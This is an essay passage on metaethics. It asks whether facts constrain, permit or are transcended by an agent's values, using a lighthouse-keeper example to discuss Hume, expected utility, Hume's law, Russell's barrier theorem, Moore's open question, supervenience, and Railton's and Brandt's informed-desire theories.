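# Facts and the values of an intelligent agent: constraint, choice or transcendence

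## Three ways facts and values can be related

Intelligent agents, which include people and some machines, form beliefs about the world and act on them to pursue what they care about. Philosophers have long asked whether knowing the facts settles what an agent values, narrows what it could value, or leaves its values unchanged. Economists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question because their models also separate an agent's beliefs from its values.

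"Fact" here means something that is the case and that a speaker can state without calling it good, bad or required. "Value" has two meanings. A held value is something an agent cares about and lets guide its choices. What is good is what is worth caring about, if anything is, whether or not a given agent cares about it. For example, money is a held value for a miser, whether or not it deserves the miser's love.

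### The lighthouse keeper

Suppose a lighthouse keeper, either a person or a machine, values keeping the lamp lit. Over one autumn, the keeper learns that ships on that coast now navigate by satellite, that a predecessor trained the keeper to be attached to the lamp, and that the oil will not last the winter. What happens to the keeper's values?

Facts can be related to an agent's values in three broad ways. Under constraint, the facts determine the agent's values. Under choice, the facts allow several sets of values, and the agent adopts one of them. Under transcendence, the agent's values can depart from facts about its origin, nature or situation.

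| The keeper learns that | Constraint | Choice | Transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ships steer by satellite | The lamp no longer helps sailors, so the keeper must stop valuing it | The keeper may watch over sailors by radio instead, or tend the lamp as a landmark for the village | The keeper may go on valuing the lamp as before, though no ship needs it |
| a predecessor trained in the attachment | The keeper's values are whatever the training made them | Knowing where the attachment came from, the keeper may keep it or try to loosen it | The keeper may come to care about something the predecessor never intended, or would have opposed |
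| the oil will not last | A lamp lit all winter is out of reach, so the keeper must drop it as a goal | The keeper may save the oil for foggy nights, or burn it all by midwinter | The keeper may still want the lamp lit all winter, and mind every dark night |

Transcendence does not require ignorance. A keeper that tends the lamp because it has never heard of satellites is making a mistake, which learning about them will correct. The harder case is a keeper that knows about the satellites and carries on. Even then, the difference between choice and transcendence can be small. Carrying on defies the facts if the keeper valued the lamp for the sailors' sake, but it is consistent with all of them if the keeper valued the light itself, because then the satellites were never relevant.

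### Held values and what is good

Held values are themselves facts. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Values Are Facts*, argues for this by way of abstractions. Temperature at a point is an abstraction, yet physicists have good standard ways to estimate it from an arrangement of particles. Hanson thinks observers can estimate a creature's values in much the same way, and lists three kinds:

- The values that best fit what the creature does and would do. A keeper that climbs the stairs every dusk, in any weather, puts a high value on the lamp in this sense.
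- The values that fit its attitudes toward actions, such as approval or wariness. These need not match its conduct. The keeper may sleep through a watch and disapprove of having slept.
- The values that fit a community's norms, meaning what its members encourage and discourage. The harbour board may have stopped minding about the lamp years ago.

The list is wider than what any single agent cares about, because the board's norms become held values of the keeper only if the keeper adopts them. It is also narrower than what many people mean by "values". One reader objected that Hanson had conflated the things people value, the supposed fact that those things are valuable, and the fact that people value them. The reader added that every sensible view already accepts facts of the last kind. Hanson had partly anticipated this objection. He said he did not know what "true" values beyond his three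 kinds could be, and suggested that talk of what is actually good expresses one more attitude.

The objection seems right. The keeper's approval of tending the lamp leaves open whether the lamp is worth tending, and Hanson's puzzlement about that question does not show that it is empty. But the more practical half of his argument still holds. Because held values are facts, evidence about them can come from many sources: the agent's other actions, its likely reactions in imagined cases, the structure of its mind, and the history that produced it. A record of the predecessor's training methods is good evidence about what the keeper cares about, but much less obviously evidence about what the keeper should care about.

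Constraint, choice and transcendence can all hold at once if we distinguish what is good from the values an agent holds. Training may have left the keeper no say in its first attachment, which is constraint. The satellite news may leave it several sensible ways to go on, which is choice. Years later it may care about things its predecessor would have hated, which is transcendence. The relation can also differ between the two senses of "value". Facts about shipwrecks might determine that tending the lamp is no longer good, while the keeper, knowing all of them, still loves it. Someone who defends constraint about what is good may therefore not disagree with someone who defends transcendence about held values.

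### Beliefs, utilities and goals

Decision theorists have a standard model of an agent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out. Probabilities represent the agent's beliefs. A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, represents its values. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

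EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

A rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the keeper thinks there is a 60% chance that some ship tonight depends on the lamp. Lighting it keeps any ship safe but burns scarce oil, and the keeper gives that outcome a utility of 5 either way. Leaving it dark has a utility of 0 if a ship needs it and 10 if none does, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the keeper lights the lamp. Then the satellite news arrives, and the probability falls to 10%. Leaving the lamp dark now has an expected utility of 9, so the keeper leaves it dark, even though none of its utilities have changed.

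The starting figures come from the encyclopedia's example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The example continues with the chance of rain still at 60%, but the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8. The walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Two agents can therefore agree on every fact and rank the outcomes the same way, yet act differently because they care about those outcomes to different degrees.

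The keeper in this calculation wants the lamp lit only because it helps keep ships safe. The lit lamp is therefore an instrumental goal, which an agent wants because it helps to reach another goal. Safe ships are a final goal, which the agent wants for its own sake. A different keeper might have a utility of 10 whenever the lamp burns and 0 otherwise. For this keeper the lit lamp is a final goal, and no news about shipping will change what the keeper does.

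The oil shortage enters the model differently, by removing acts. The keeper can no longer keep the lamp lit all winter, so it has to choose among lesser outcomes, though it can still rank the unreachable one first. The training does not enter the model, because a utility function does not specify its own origin. A keeper will respond to learning about its training only if that bears on something it already cares about, such as having goals of its own making.

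The model's mathematics is compatible with two readings of utility. Most decision theorists read it as a measure of the agent's preferences, but the philosopher John Broome reads it as a measure of which outcomes are objectively better. The model also treats beliefs and values as independent of each other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that decision theorists merely assume this independence, whereas in living organisms knowledge and values evolved together in the service of survival and growth. The objection is fair against anyone who treats the formula as a discovery about minds. A mathematician can pair any probabilities with any utilities, but it does not follow that evolution or an engineer could build every such agent.

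### Hume on reason and the passions

The idea that beliefs guide action but do not motivate it is much older than decision theory. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning discovers relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or causes and effects, and neither kind of discovery matters to a person who is indifferent to everything involved. Reason, he wrote, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where "passions" includes desires as well as emotions. Hume thought that a passion does not represent anything, and so cannot be false. People may loosely call it unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work. Once the belief is corrected, the desire gives way without a struggle,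 as happened with the keeper that lit the lamp for the sailors. If no false belief is involved, Hume held, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason.

Millican (2023), in *Hume*, warns that readers often caricature Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions as meaning that human reason is wholly powerless. Hume gave reason a large role in finding means to people's ends. It is less clear whether he thought reason also requires people to take those means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, some interpreters hold that he did, and others that he recognised no rational requirements on action at all. A keeper that wants ships safe and knows a radio warning would save one, but leaves the radio off, is irrational on the first interpretation but not on the second.

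A different worry concerns the ends themselves. *Hume on Rational Final Ends* recalls John Rawls's example of a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. He may have no false beliefs and excellent counting methods, yet many people will still feel that something has gone wrong with his reason. It is hard to tell from the example alone whether this feeling reflects a real failure of reason or only how odd the man is. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist*, identify the crux of the debate over facts and values as whether anyone can rationally criticise an end as well as the means to it. Empiricists in Hume's tradition tend to answer no, and rationalists in Kant's tradition answer yes.

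### Four senses of "fix"

Constraint is the claim that facts fix values, but "fix" can mean four things. Facts might cause an agent to hold a value, give a rational agent sufficient reason to hold it, make it true that something is good, or logically entail that it is good. An argument can establish one of these without establishing the others.

The predecessor's training caused the keeper's attachment, which explains why the keeper climbs the stairs but does not count in favour of climbing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action, reasons for which someone acts, and reasons that merely explain what someone did. The training is a reason of the third kind, while the keeper itself climbs for the sake of the lamp. Causal fixing raises the questions of how evolution, upbringing and the need to stay in existence shape what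 agents value, whether an agent can ever depart from what shaped it, and what happens to a value when the agent comes to describe the world in new terms.

A fact gives sufficient reason when it favours a response strongly enough to justify it, whatever the agent goes on to do. Philosophers disagree about where such reasons come from. On desire-based accounts, the satellite news gives the keeper a reason to save oil only if saving oil serves something the keeper wants. On value-based accounts, it gives the keeper a reason if saving oil serves a valuable end. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, describes an objection that makes a stronger claim, that certain true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, so an agent with enough knowledge could not have just any goals. If Hume was right, there are no such beliefs. What full information would do to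 an agent's values therefore depends on whether facts can "fix" values in this sense. So does the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* presents as a narrower claim related to Hume's view. Which values an agent has reason to choose, and whether it has reason to keep them within the limits that facts set, also depend on this.

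The remaining two senses concern what is good, and people often confuse them. The facts might entail what is good, so that someone could deduce it from them, or they might settle what is good even if nobody could deduce it. The presence of H2O in a cistern makes it the case that the cistern holds water, yet nobody could derive the second statement from the first by logic alone. Facts about sailors might likewise make it the case that tending the lamp is good without entailing that it is. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, used this point to show that a logical gap between "is" and "ought" does not threaten naturalism about value, the view that facts about what is good are natural facts, open to broadly scientific inquiry. *Grounding the autonomy of Ethics* (2015) goes further and argues that philosophers have focused on the wrong gap. On this account, they care mainly about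 whether non-ethical facts fully ground ethical ones, and entailment is a side issue.

The worry about deduction goes back to a remark of Hume's, which closes a section of the *Treatise* (Hume Texts Online) arguing that reason alone does not discover vice and virtue. Hume had just written that someone who examines a wilful murder will find no matter of fact that is its vice until they look within and find their own disapproval. He then observed that writers on morality move without notice from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, they need to explain how it can follow from premises that lack it. "Ships no longer use the lamp, so the keeper ought to put it out" is an inference of this kind. Most twentieth-century readers took Hume to mean that no such inference is valid, a thesis now known as Hume's law, which some philosophers have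 since tried to prove. Others think he made the more modest claim that people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice through feeling and could not get them by reasoning alone. On that reading, a keeper that has already learned to feel disapproval may properly argue from facts about shipwrecks to a conclusion about what it ought to do.

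## Whether facts entail or settle what is good

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. According to Hume's law, no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a normative conclusion, meaning one about what ought to happen, what is permissible or what is good. A lighthouse keeper might argue that keepers ought to put out the lamp because ships now navigate by satellite and no longer use it. Adding the premise that keepers ought to put out lamps no ship uses makes the argument valid, but that premise already contains an "ought".

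The law is false in this simple form, although it looks obvious. Since 1960, logicians have been looking for a true version.

### Two counterexamples

The logician Arthur Prior published the best-known counterexamples in 1960. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, reduces them to a dilemma. Tea-drinking is common in England. Any statement "A" entails "A or B", so this fact entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot. If this "or" sentence is normative, the law fails, because a plain fact about tea entails it.

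If the "or" sentence is instead descriptive, Prior can combine it with the claim that tea-drinking is not common in England, which is false but descriptive. Together they entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot, which is clearly normative. So whichever way the sentence is classified, a valid argument using only the logic of "or" and "not" leads from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion.

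Most readers feel that the tea argument is a cheat, and two early repairs of the law were attempts to explain why. In 1989 Pigden pointed out that the first inference stays valid if "ought to be shot" is replaced with "is a hedgehog". In 1997 Gerhard Schurz replaced only what follows the "ought", since the fact about tea equally entails that either tea-drinking is common or every New Zealander ought to be pampered. Both men proved that when "ought" appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, one of these kinds of replacement leaves the argument valid.

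The philosopher George Mavrodes found a different kind of counterexample in 1964. Many people accept that "ought" implies "can". If it does, then "cannot" implies "not obliged", and this argument is valid: the keeper cannot keep the lamp lit all winter, so it is not the case that the keeper ought to. The argument moves from a fact about what the keeper can do to a conclusion about obligation. Closely related principles also license the step from "this is necessary" to "this is permitted". That conclusion contains no denial, so it avoids the objection that a denial of obligation is not really normative.

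Pigden's repair deals with Mavrodes by not counting the logic of "ought" and "can" as logic. This is a serious drawback because, as the logician Gillian Russell points out in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, nobody denies that "possibly p" follows from "p" just because "possibly" appears only in the conclusion.

### Russell's barrier theorem

The theorem depends on whether a sentence could change from true to false if the standards changed and everything else stayed the same, rather than on a list of normative words. Russell uses simple mathematical models to make this exact.

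1. A model has a set W of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. Some of the worlds in W form a non-empty set S, the "superb" worlds, where everything is as it ought to be.
2. "It ought to be that p" is true in the model if p holds in every superb world. "It is permitted that p" is true if p holds in at least one of them. "Necessarily p" is true if p holds in every world in W.
3. An S-shift of a model changes which worlds are superb and leaves the rest alone.
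4. A sentence is normative if some model makes it true and an S-shift of that model makes it false. The same test applies to a set of premises taken together.
5. An argument is valid if every model that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true.

For example, suppose there are two worlds, one where the lamp is lit and one where it is dark, and the lit world is actual. If only the lit world is superb, "the lamp ought to be lit" is true. If only the dark world is superb, that sentence is false, so it is normative. "The lamp is lit" is true in both cases, so it is descriptive.

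The proof is short. Let Γ be a set of descriptive premises and φ a normative conclusion. Suppose that some model M makes Γ true, and that some S-shift of M, called N, makes φ false. Because Γ is descriptive, the shift cannot have made it false, so Γ is still true in N. But then N has true premises and a false conclusion, and the argument is invalid. The theorem follows:

Γ does not entail φ, unless φ is true in every S-shift of every model of Γ.

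The "unless" clause adds the restriction missing from the simple version of the law, so Russell can accept that Prior's and Mavrodes's arguments are valid and still keep the law.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Why the law survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea-drinking is common, so either it is common or New Zealanders ought to be shot | Descriptive | Normative | The "unless" clause applies: no change of standards makes tea-drinking rare |
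| Tea-drinking is not common; either it is common or New Zealanders ought to be shot; so they ought to be shot | Normative, taken together | Normative | The law covers only descriptive premises |
| The lamp cannot stay lit, so it is not the case that it ought to | Descriptive | Normative | The "unless" clause applies: if no world has the lamp lit all winter, no superb world does |
| Tea-drinking is common, so New Zealanders either ought or ought not to be shot, in the sense that the obligation exists or it does not | Descriptive | Descriptive | The conclusion is true under any standards |

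For descriptive premises, the "unless" clause applies exactly when the argument is valid. Whenever the clause applies, the argument is valid, because every model counts as an S-shift of itself. Conversely, if descriptive premises entail a conclusion, every S-shift leaves the premises true, and so leaves the conclusion true as well. The theorem therefore rules out only arguments that were already invalid.

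The theorem describes the valid arguments that lead from facts to norms. Their conclusions hold whatever the standards are, so long as the facts are as stated. No such argument can help a keeper decide between two sets of standards, because descriptive premises never rule out any choice of superb worlds. This is probably close to what people had in mind when they found the law obvious, but it is weaker than a ban on all arguments from facts to norms.

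### What the proof leaves open

Russell's theorem replaced an earlier one that Greg Restall and Russell published in 2010, which had no "unless" clause. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, raised two problems for the earlier version. First, in models like these, "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", although necessity does not depend on standards. Second, the definition of "normative" was too narrow. A sentence counted as normative only if, wherever it was true, a change to the model could make it false. "Every citizen ought to vote" fails this test because it is true under any standards where there are no citizens, so the 2010 theorem did not cover this ordinary moral claim.

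The newer theorem answers both points. A sentence now counts as normative if there is even one model in which a shift makes it false, so "if Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" qualifies. The "unless" clause handles necessity. It also accounts for an inference that Vranas had called vacuous. "No one is a citizen" entails that every citizen ought to vote, but also that every citizen ought to murder.

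In *Model Theory, Hume’s Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, Woods and Maguire make a more serious objection to the 2010 theorem and to a similar one by the philosopher Daniel Singer. These theorems let standards vary while the facts stay fixed, but moral philosophers disagree about whether standards can vary in this way. Some hold that certain moral claims are true simply because of the concepts in them, for instance that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you. If they are right, that claim is true under all genuine standards, so a test based on changing the standards classes it as descriptive.

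Singer's test can also class a factual statement as ethical. John Searle argued in 1964 that an "ought" can be derived from an "is", because saying "I promise to pay you five dollars" in the right circumstances creates an obligation as a matter of what promising is. But if promises and obligations are linked by definition, a change in what people owe brings a change in what they have said, and the test classes a plain report of someone's speech as ethical. Searle's derivation then starts from an ethical premise, so it no longer refutes the law that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is". Woods and Maguire add that the method has little to do with ethics in particular, since replacing the norms with a favourite octopus lets the same proof establish a barrier between octopus-free premises and conclusions about the octopus.

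A defender can reply that the theorems concern logic alone, which does not depend on what "wrong" or "promise" means. Woods and Maguire grant that a purely logical gap exists, but find it uninteresting. Their paper does not discuss the newer theorem, though most of their criticism applies to it too, since any non-empty set of worlds may still count as superb. Russell accepts that changing the logic changes which sentences fall on which side, and takes the barrier's survival as a sign of robustness. To the critics, the same fact suggests that the barrier results entirely from how sentences are classified. They seem right if the law is supposed to reveal something about the nature of value, but a logical gap is enough if the law is only a reminder to look for the missing premise in an argument.

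Pigden, who calls Russell's book brilliant, also warns against concluding too much from Hume's law. Russell proves similar barriers between particular and universal claims, between claims about the past and the future, between claims about what is and what must be, and between impersonal claims and claims about "I" or "here". Nobody concludes from the barrier between past and future that statements about the future are neither true nor false. It would be just as hasty to conclude from Hume's law that there are no facts about what is good.

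One of Russell's examples, adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, illustrates this. Two gods live on different mountains, and each knows every truth that a speaker can state without words like "I" and "here". One is generous, and the other is angry and hurls thunderbolts. Neither can deduce "I am the angry god" from what it knows, even though the sentence is true for one of them.

### Words that describe and evaluate together

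Schurz classes Prior's "or" sentence as mixed, neither purely descriptive nor purely normative. Its two halves are still easy to separate, since one is about tea and the other about what ought to happen. The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that a great deal of ordinary language cannot be divided in this way. A historian who calls a king cruel uses one word both to describe how the king behaved and to condemn it. Putnam called this the entanglement of fact and value.

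Putnam concluded that no value-free description picks out exactly the cruel acts. The natural alternative is to split "cruel" into a description, something like "deliberately causes great suffering", and added disapproval. But surgeons who operated before anaesthetics deliberately caused great suffering, and most of them were not cruel. Excluding them requires a qualification such as "needless" or "unjustified", which is also evaluative. People learn to apply the word by coming to understand what is bad about cruelty.

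"The harbour board was cruel to the keeper, so it did something bad" looks like a valid argument from a description to a value, so it may seem to refute Hume's law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) mentions an easy reply from the philosopher Frank Jackson, which is to count "cruel" and every other doubtful word as normative. The argument about the board then has a normative premise and doesn't refute the law.

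If facts must be free of evaluation, then much of what people know about one another, such as who is brave, rude or cruel, is not purely factual. Putnam's point is therefore a better objection to a sharp division between facts and values than to the law.

### Moore's open question

Facts might settle what is good even if they do not entail it. Naturalists about value explain how by holding that facts about what is good are themselves natural facts. Non-naturalists agree that there are facts about what is good and that these do not depend on anyone's opinion, but hold that they are a distinct kind of fact, neither natural nor supernatural.

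The classic case against naturalism is G. E. Moore's open question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903). It relies on a test for definitions, which *Naturalism in Metaethics* (Suikkanen, 2016) explains with the word "vixen". Because "vixen" means "female fox", someone who knows the word cannot seriously ask, "This is a female fox, but is it a vixen?" The question is closed. If "good" meant "pleasant", the question "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be closed too. Yet it is open, because people who know what both words mean can still wonder about the answer. Moore thought the same would be true of any other natural property, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

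Critics have attacked the test from several sides.

- William Frankena complained in 1939 that it begs the question. People who really believe that "good" means "pleasant" will say that the question is closed.
- Correct definitions are not always obvious. Speakers can follow the rules of grammar all their lives and fail to recognise a rule when they see it written down, and "good" might have a definition that is equally hard to recognise.
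- Moore tried only a handful of definitions. If "good" has one correct definition, there are infinitely many wrong ones, and a few failures are what anyone should expect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* sets out a more careful version of the argument that Moore's defenders can use. In this version, the best explanation of why these questions *seem* open to competent speakers is that they are open. The argument no longer assumes its conclusion, but the questions may seem open for other reasons. Expressivists, for example, hold that judging something good involves desiring it or being in some similar state. On their view, the question stays open because people can know that something is pleasant and still have to decide whether to favour it.

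The most influential reply accepts the test but denies that it shows much. Moore inferred a claim about properties from a claim about words. Water is H2O, but "water" does not mean "H2O", and before modern chemistry a competent speaker could have wondered whether the two were the same. Chemists discovered by investigation that they are. Similarly, goodness might be identical to some natural property even if the meaning of "good" does not reveal it. Most philosophers now accept that Moore's argument, at best, refutes the view that "good" is synonymous with some natural description.

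The water analogy shows only that naturalism is possible. It leaves open what would identify goodness with a natural property, as chemistry identified water with H2O. Naturalists have made several proposals. David Copp identifies being good with being conducive to social cooperation, and Peter Railton starts from what people would want if they were fully informed. Nicholas Sturgeon holds that goodness is a natural property but doesn't translate "good" into other terms, because we may have no other name for that property.

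Non-naturalists such as David Enoch reply that normative and natural properties are "just too different" to be identical. Natural facts are about how the world is, and no number of them seems to amount to the fact that something matters. Mark Schroeder suggests that the properties seem so different because our normative and natural concepts are not linked, which is compatible with both kinds of concept referring to a single property. Enoch thinks non-naturalism better explains why the concepts are not linked. Both sides are then appealing to much the same intuition that Moore began with, and it does not seem able to decide between them.

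### Supervenience

There is more agreement that the moral *supervenes* on the rest, meaning that two things cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. If two lighthouse keepers were exactly alike, including in their history, their thoughts and their effects on sailors, it would be very strange to hold that one was good and the other was not. R. M. Hare argued similarly that if St Francis was a good man, anyone just like him in every other way would have to be good too.

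Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, gives the standard formal version, known as strong supervenience. Let α be the family of moral properties and β the family of base properties, and read □ as "necessarily":

□(∀F in α)(∀x)[Fx → (∃G in β)(Gx & □(∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

In words, necessarily, anything with a moral property F also has some base property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. G can be very complicated. The formula does not specify which base properties matter, so utilitarians and their opponents can both accept it.

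The inner □ makes the claim strong. Without it, the formula would require only that things match *within* each possible world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* points out, right acts could then be those that maximise happiness in one world and those that obey Kant's categorical imperative in another, with no explanation of the difference. Philosophers usually take the inner □ to express metaphysical necessity, the kind by which gold atoms must have 79 protons.

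It is surprisingly hard to say which properties belong in β. Limiting them to "natural" properties would leave out any gods, whose actions might make a moral difference. Limiting them to "non-moral" properties would exclude pleasantness, for example, if goodness turns out to be pleasantness, since pleasantness would then be a moral property. Väyrynen counts a property as a base property if it is not a moral property of the special kind that non-naturalists posit and its correct analysis does not mention one.

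Supervenience is a weaker relation than settling. When one family of properties supervenes on another, the two vary together, but neither has to explain the other, and every family of properties supervenes on itself. Karen Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports wide agreement that supervenience does not fully capture the idea of one thing determining another. Still, if facts do settle what is good, we should expect what is good to supervene on them.

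Some philosophers have worried that supervenience would contradict Hume's law, since the facts would then guarantee the values. Pigden replies that the guarantee is not logical. "If the facts are like this, then the act is wrong" may be necessarily true, but not because of its logical form. Woods and Maguire show that a complete description of the facts does entail the norms if we build strong supervenience into Singer's models, by excluding any two cases that agree on all the facts but differ in their norms. So whether facts entail values depends on which necessary truths we count as logical.

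### Why supervenience troubles non-naturalists

Naturalists can easily explain supervenience. If goodness is a natural property, two things with all the same natural properties must be equally good. Non-naturalists cannot give this explanation, because they hold that goodness is a different kind of property from everything it supervenes on. They have to explain in some other way why two acts could not be alike in every other respect and differ only in goodness.

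Väyrynen breaks the challenge into three claims: strong supervenience is true; non-naturalists have to treat it as a brute connection, necessary but without explanation, between two quite different kinds of property; and commitment to such connections counts significantly against a theory. The last claim is deliberately modest, since a theory with enough other merits could still be acceptable. Non-naturalists have tried at least four replies.

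One reply is that the concept of goodness rules out exact duplicates differing in goodness, so anyone who thinks they could differ has not understood the word "good" and there is nothing left to explain. Väyrynen answers that even if attracting iron were part of the concept of a magnet, physicists would still have to explain how magnets do it. The reply also leaves unexplained how any particular base property brings goodness with it, even if the concept guarantees that some base property or other does.

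Russ Shafer-Landau has suggested that moral facts consist entirely of non-moral facts. Jane's generosity, for example, would consist of facts about her readiness to help people in need. This would explain supervenience well, but moral facts would no longer seem to be a distinct kind of fact, and the view starts to resemble naturalism.

**The basic truths are all necessary.** T. M. Scanlon distinguishes ordinary truths about reasons from pure ones. It is an ordinary truth that the sharpness of a metal edge is a reason not to press your hand against it. This depends on the contingent fact that the edge is sharp. The pure truth is that *if* an edge is sharp, its sharpness is a reason of this kind, and that is necessary. Ordinary reasons vary with the facts because they are partly made of facts. But Scanlon's pure truths are necessary and unexplained, so the original problem seems to arise again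 for them.

Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen deny that moral facts supervene on non-moral facts. They accept that basic moral principles would have held however the other facts had turned out, which is close to G. A. Cohen's view that some principles rest on no facts. But they deny that the basic principles are metaphysically necessary. On their view, there is a possible world exactly like ours in every non-moral respect but with different moral principles. Väyrynen objects that people would then be extraordinarily lucky to have true moral beliefs, since in some such world it is monstrous for parents to raise their children with care, and everyone there has the same moral beliefs as people here.

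Fine and Rosen's view matters beyond the debate about non-naturalism. If it is correct, the facts by themselves do not settle what is good, since the same facts could hold alongside different principles.

McPherson concludes in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience* that non-naturalists have few attractive options. That seems a fair assessment of the four replies, but it doesn't refute non-naturalism. Some non-naturalists question the methodological principle behind the challenge, and those who believe in necessary moral laws can simply accept the drawback.

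Frank Jackson has tried to use supervenience to prove naturalism directly. He takes a complete natural description of every possible wrong act and joins the descriptions with "or" to define one long disjunctive property. By supervenience, necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it has this property. Jackson adds the premise that properties which necessarily go together are identical, and concludes that wrongness is the disjunctive property, which he takes to be natural. The added premise is doubtful, because having three sides and having three angles look like different properties, even though every triangle necessarily has both. Critics also doubt that an endless list joined by "or" defines a natural property.

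### Settled, but not deducible

Facts could settle what is good even though no argument from facts alone establishes it, as with the H2O in the cistern. Suppose, for illustration, that being good is the same thing as preventing suffering. Then if tending the lamp prevents suffering, it is good, but a keeper could accept that it prevents suffering and still doubt, without contradiction, that it is good. Adding the identity as a premise would make the argument valid, but the keeper would have to find out in some other way that the identity is true. A non-naturalist who believes in necessary moral laws can give a similar account, with a law in place of the identity.

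The failure to deduce values from facts is therefore weak evidence that values are independent of facts, and no evidence that facts settle values. Supervenience gives some support to the idea that facts settle values, but it does not identify which facts do so. People who agree on every fact about ships and oil could still disagree about whether the lamp is worth tending.

Even if the facts settle what is good, an agent who knows them may not care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-naturalism observes that some people make sound moral judgements and remain unmoved by them. A schoolyard bully may know that an act is cruel and find it attractive for that reason. For expressivists, judging that something is good already involves wanting it, but knowing the facts still guarantees neither the judgement nor the desire. As Suikkanen explains their view, no belief about natural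 properties can settle what a person desires. Knowing that it is sunny, for example, moves people to go outside only if they want to be in the sun.

Michael Smith defends a more moderate connection, on which people who judge that they are morally required to do something will be motivated to do it unless they are practically irrational. If Smith is right, a rational keeper that judges it wrong to burn the last of the oil will have some motivation to save it. But the motivation comes from the judgement, and a keeper can know everything about the oil without making that judgement.

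## What full information would do to an agent's values

A keeper that knows everything about the oil may still not care whether it lasts. But there may also be a fact about what the keeper *would* want if it knew everything relevant and reasoned without error, and several philosophers have proposed that an agent's good consists in what it would want under those conditions. If they are right, goodness could be identical with a natural property, as water is with H2O. Facts would then constrain what is good for an agent. But they would include facts about the agent's own psychology, so different things could be good for two keepers on the same stretch of coast.

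### A fully informed counterpart

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the best-known version. It concerns what is good *for* someone, which he calls non-moral goodness and treats separately from what is morally right. In *Facts and Values* (1986), he describes his strategy as hardening up values, whereas others might try to bring facts and values closer by softening up facts. His example is a traveller named Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk.

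1. Start with the actual agent, A. Lonnie wants milk, much as he finds sugar sweet: the response depends on how he is built, what milk is like and the circumstances. People often want things out of ignorance, so the want alone does not make milk good for him.
2. Imagine a counterpart, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A and A's surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in reasoning about means. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse.
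3. Ask what A+ would want A to want, supposing that A+ were to find himself in A's place. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful.
4. Identify the facts that lead A+ to this answer. They include Lonnie's dehydration, his digestion, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and the drinks he can get. These facts, which Railton calls the reduction basis, make it true that clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

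Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an interest that A has in virtue of such facts. It is intrinsically good for A if that interest does not depend on any of A's other interests.

What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself would be a poor guide for Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus already has all the information, so he has no use for more, but he may well want Lonnie to be curious. Similarly, someone who had mastered mathematics might want a hard theorem to prove, which would be of little use to a version of that person who never learned algebra.

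One objection is that a good adviser recommends clear fluids because they are good for Lonnie, so the recommendation cannot be what makes them good. Railton agrees, and compares the case to radioactive decay. If the laws of physics give an event a probability of one fifth, an ideally informed physicist will expect it to that degree, but that expectation does not make the probability one fifth. This reply avoids the objection but raises another question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what makes this particular set of facts count as Lonnie's good, if his counterpart's advice does not make clear fluids good for him.

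Railton answers partly that the notion explains events. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. On Railton's account, Tad does better because his wants fit his interests better. People can also learn by trial and error to want what suits them. Greif (2023), in *Ethics and Naturalism*, doubts that goodness adds anything to these explanations, since the wants of informed counterparts and the effects of satisfying them seem to explain the same events. Greif also points out that chemists had evidence that water is H2O, whereas Railton offers his definition as a proposal, to be judged by its clarity, fit with intuition and usefulness in theories. This criticism seems fair, since it is hard to think of an experiment that would test the definition.

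### Exposing desires to the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires one at a time through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that a person undergoes this test by repeatedly bringing relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Nothing else may influence the person, so Brandt ruled out praise, punishment, evaluative language, the prestige of a teacher and even induced relaxation. A desire is rational if it would survive this test and irrational otherwise. Brandt proposed that moral philosophy could replace "good" with "rationally desired" without losing anything important.

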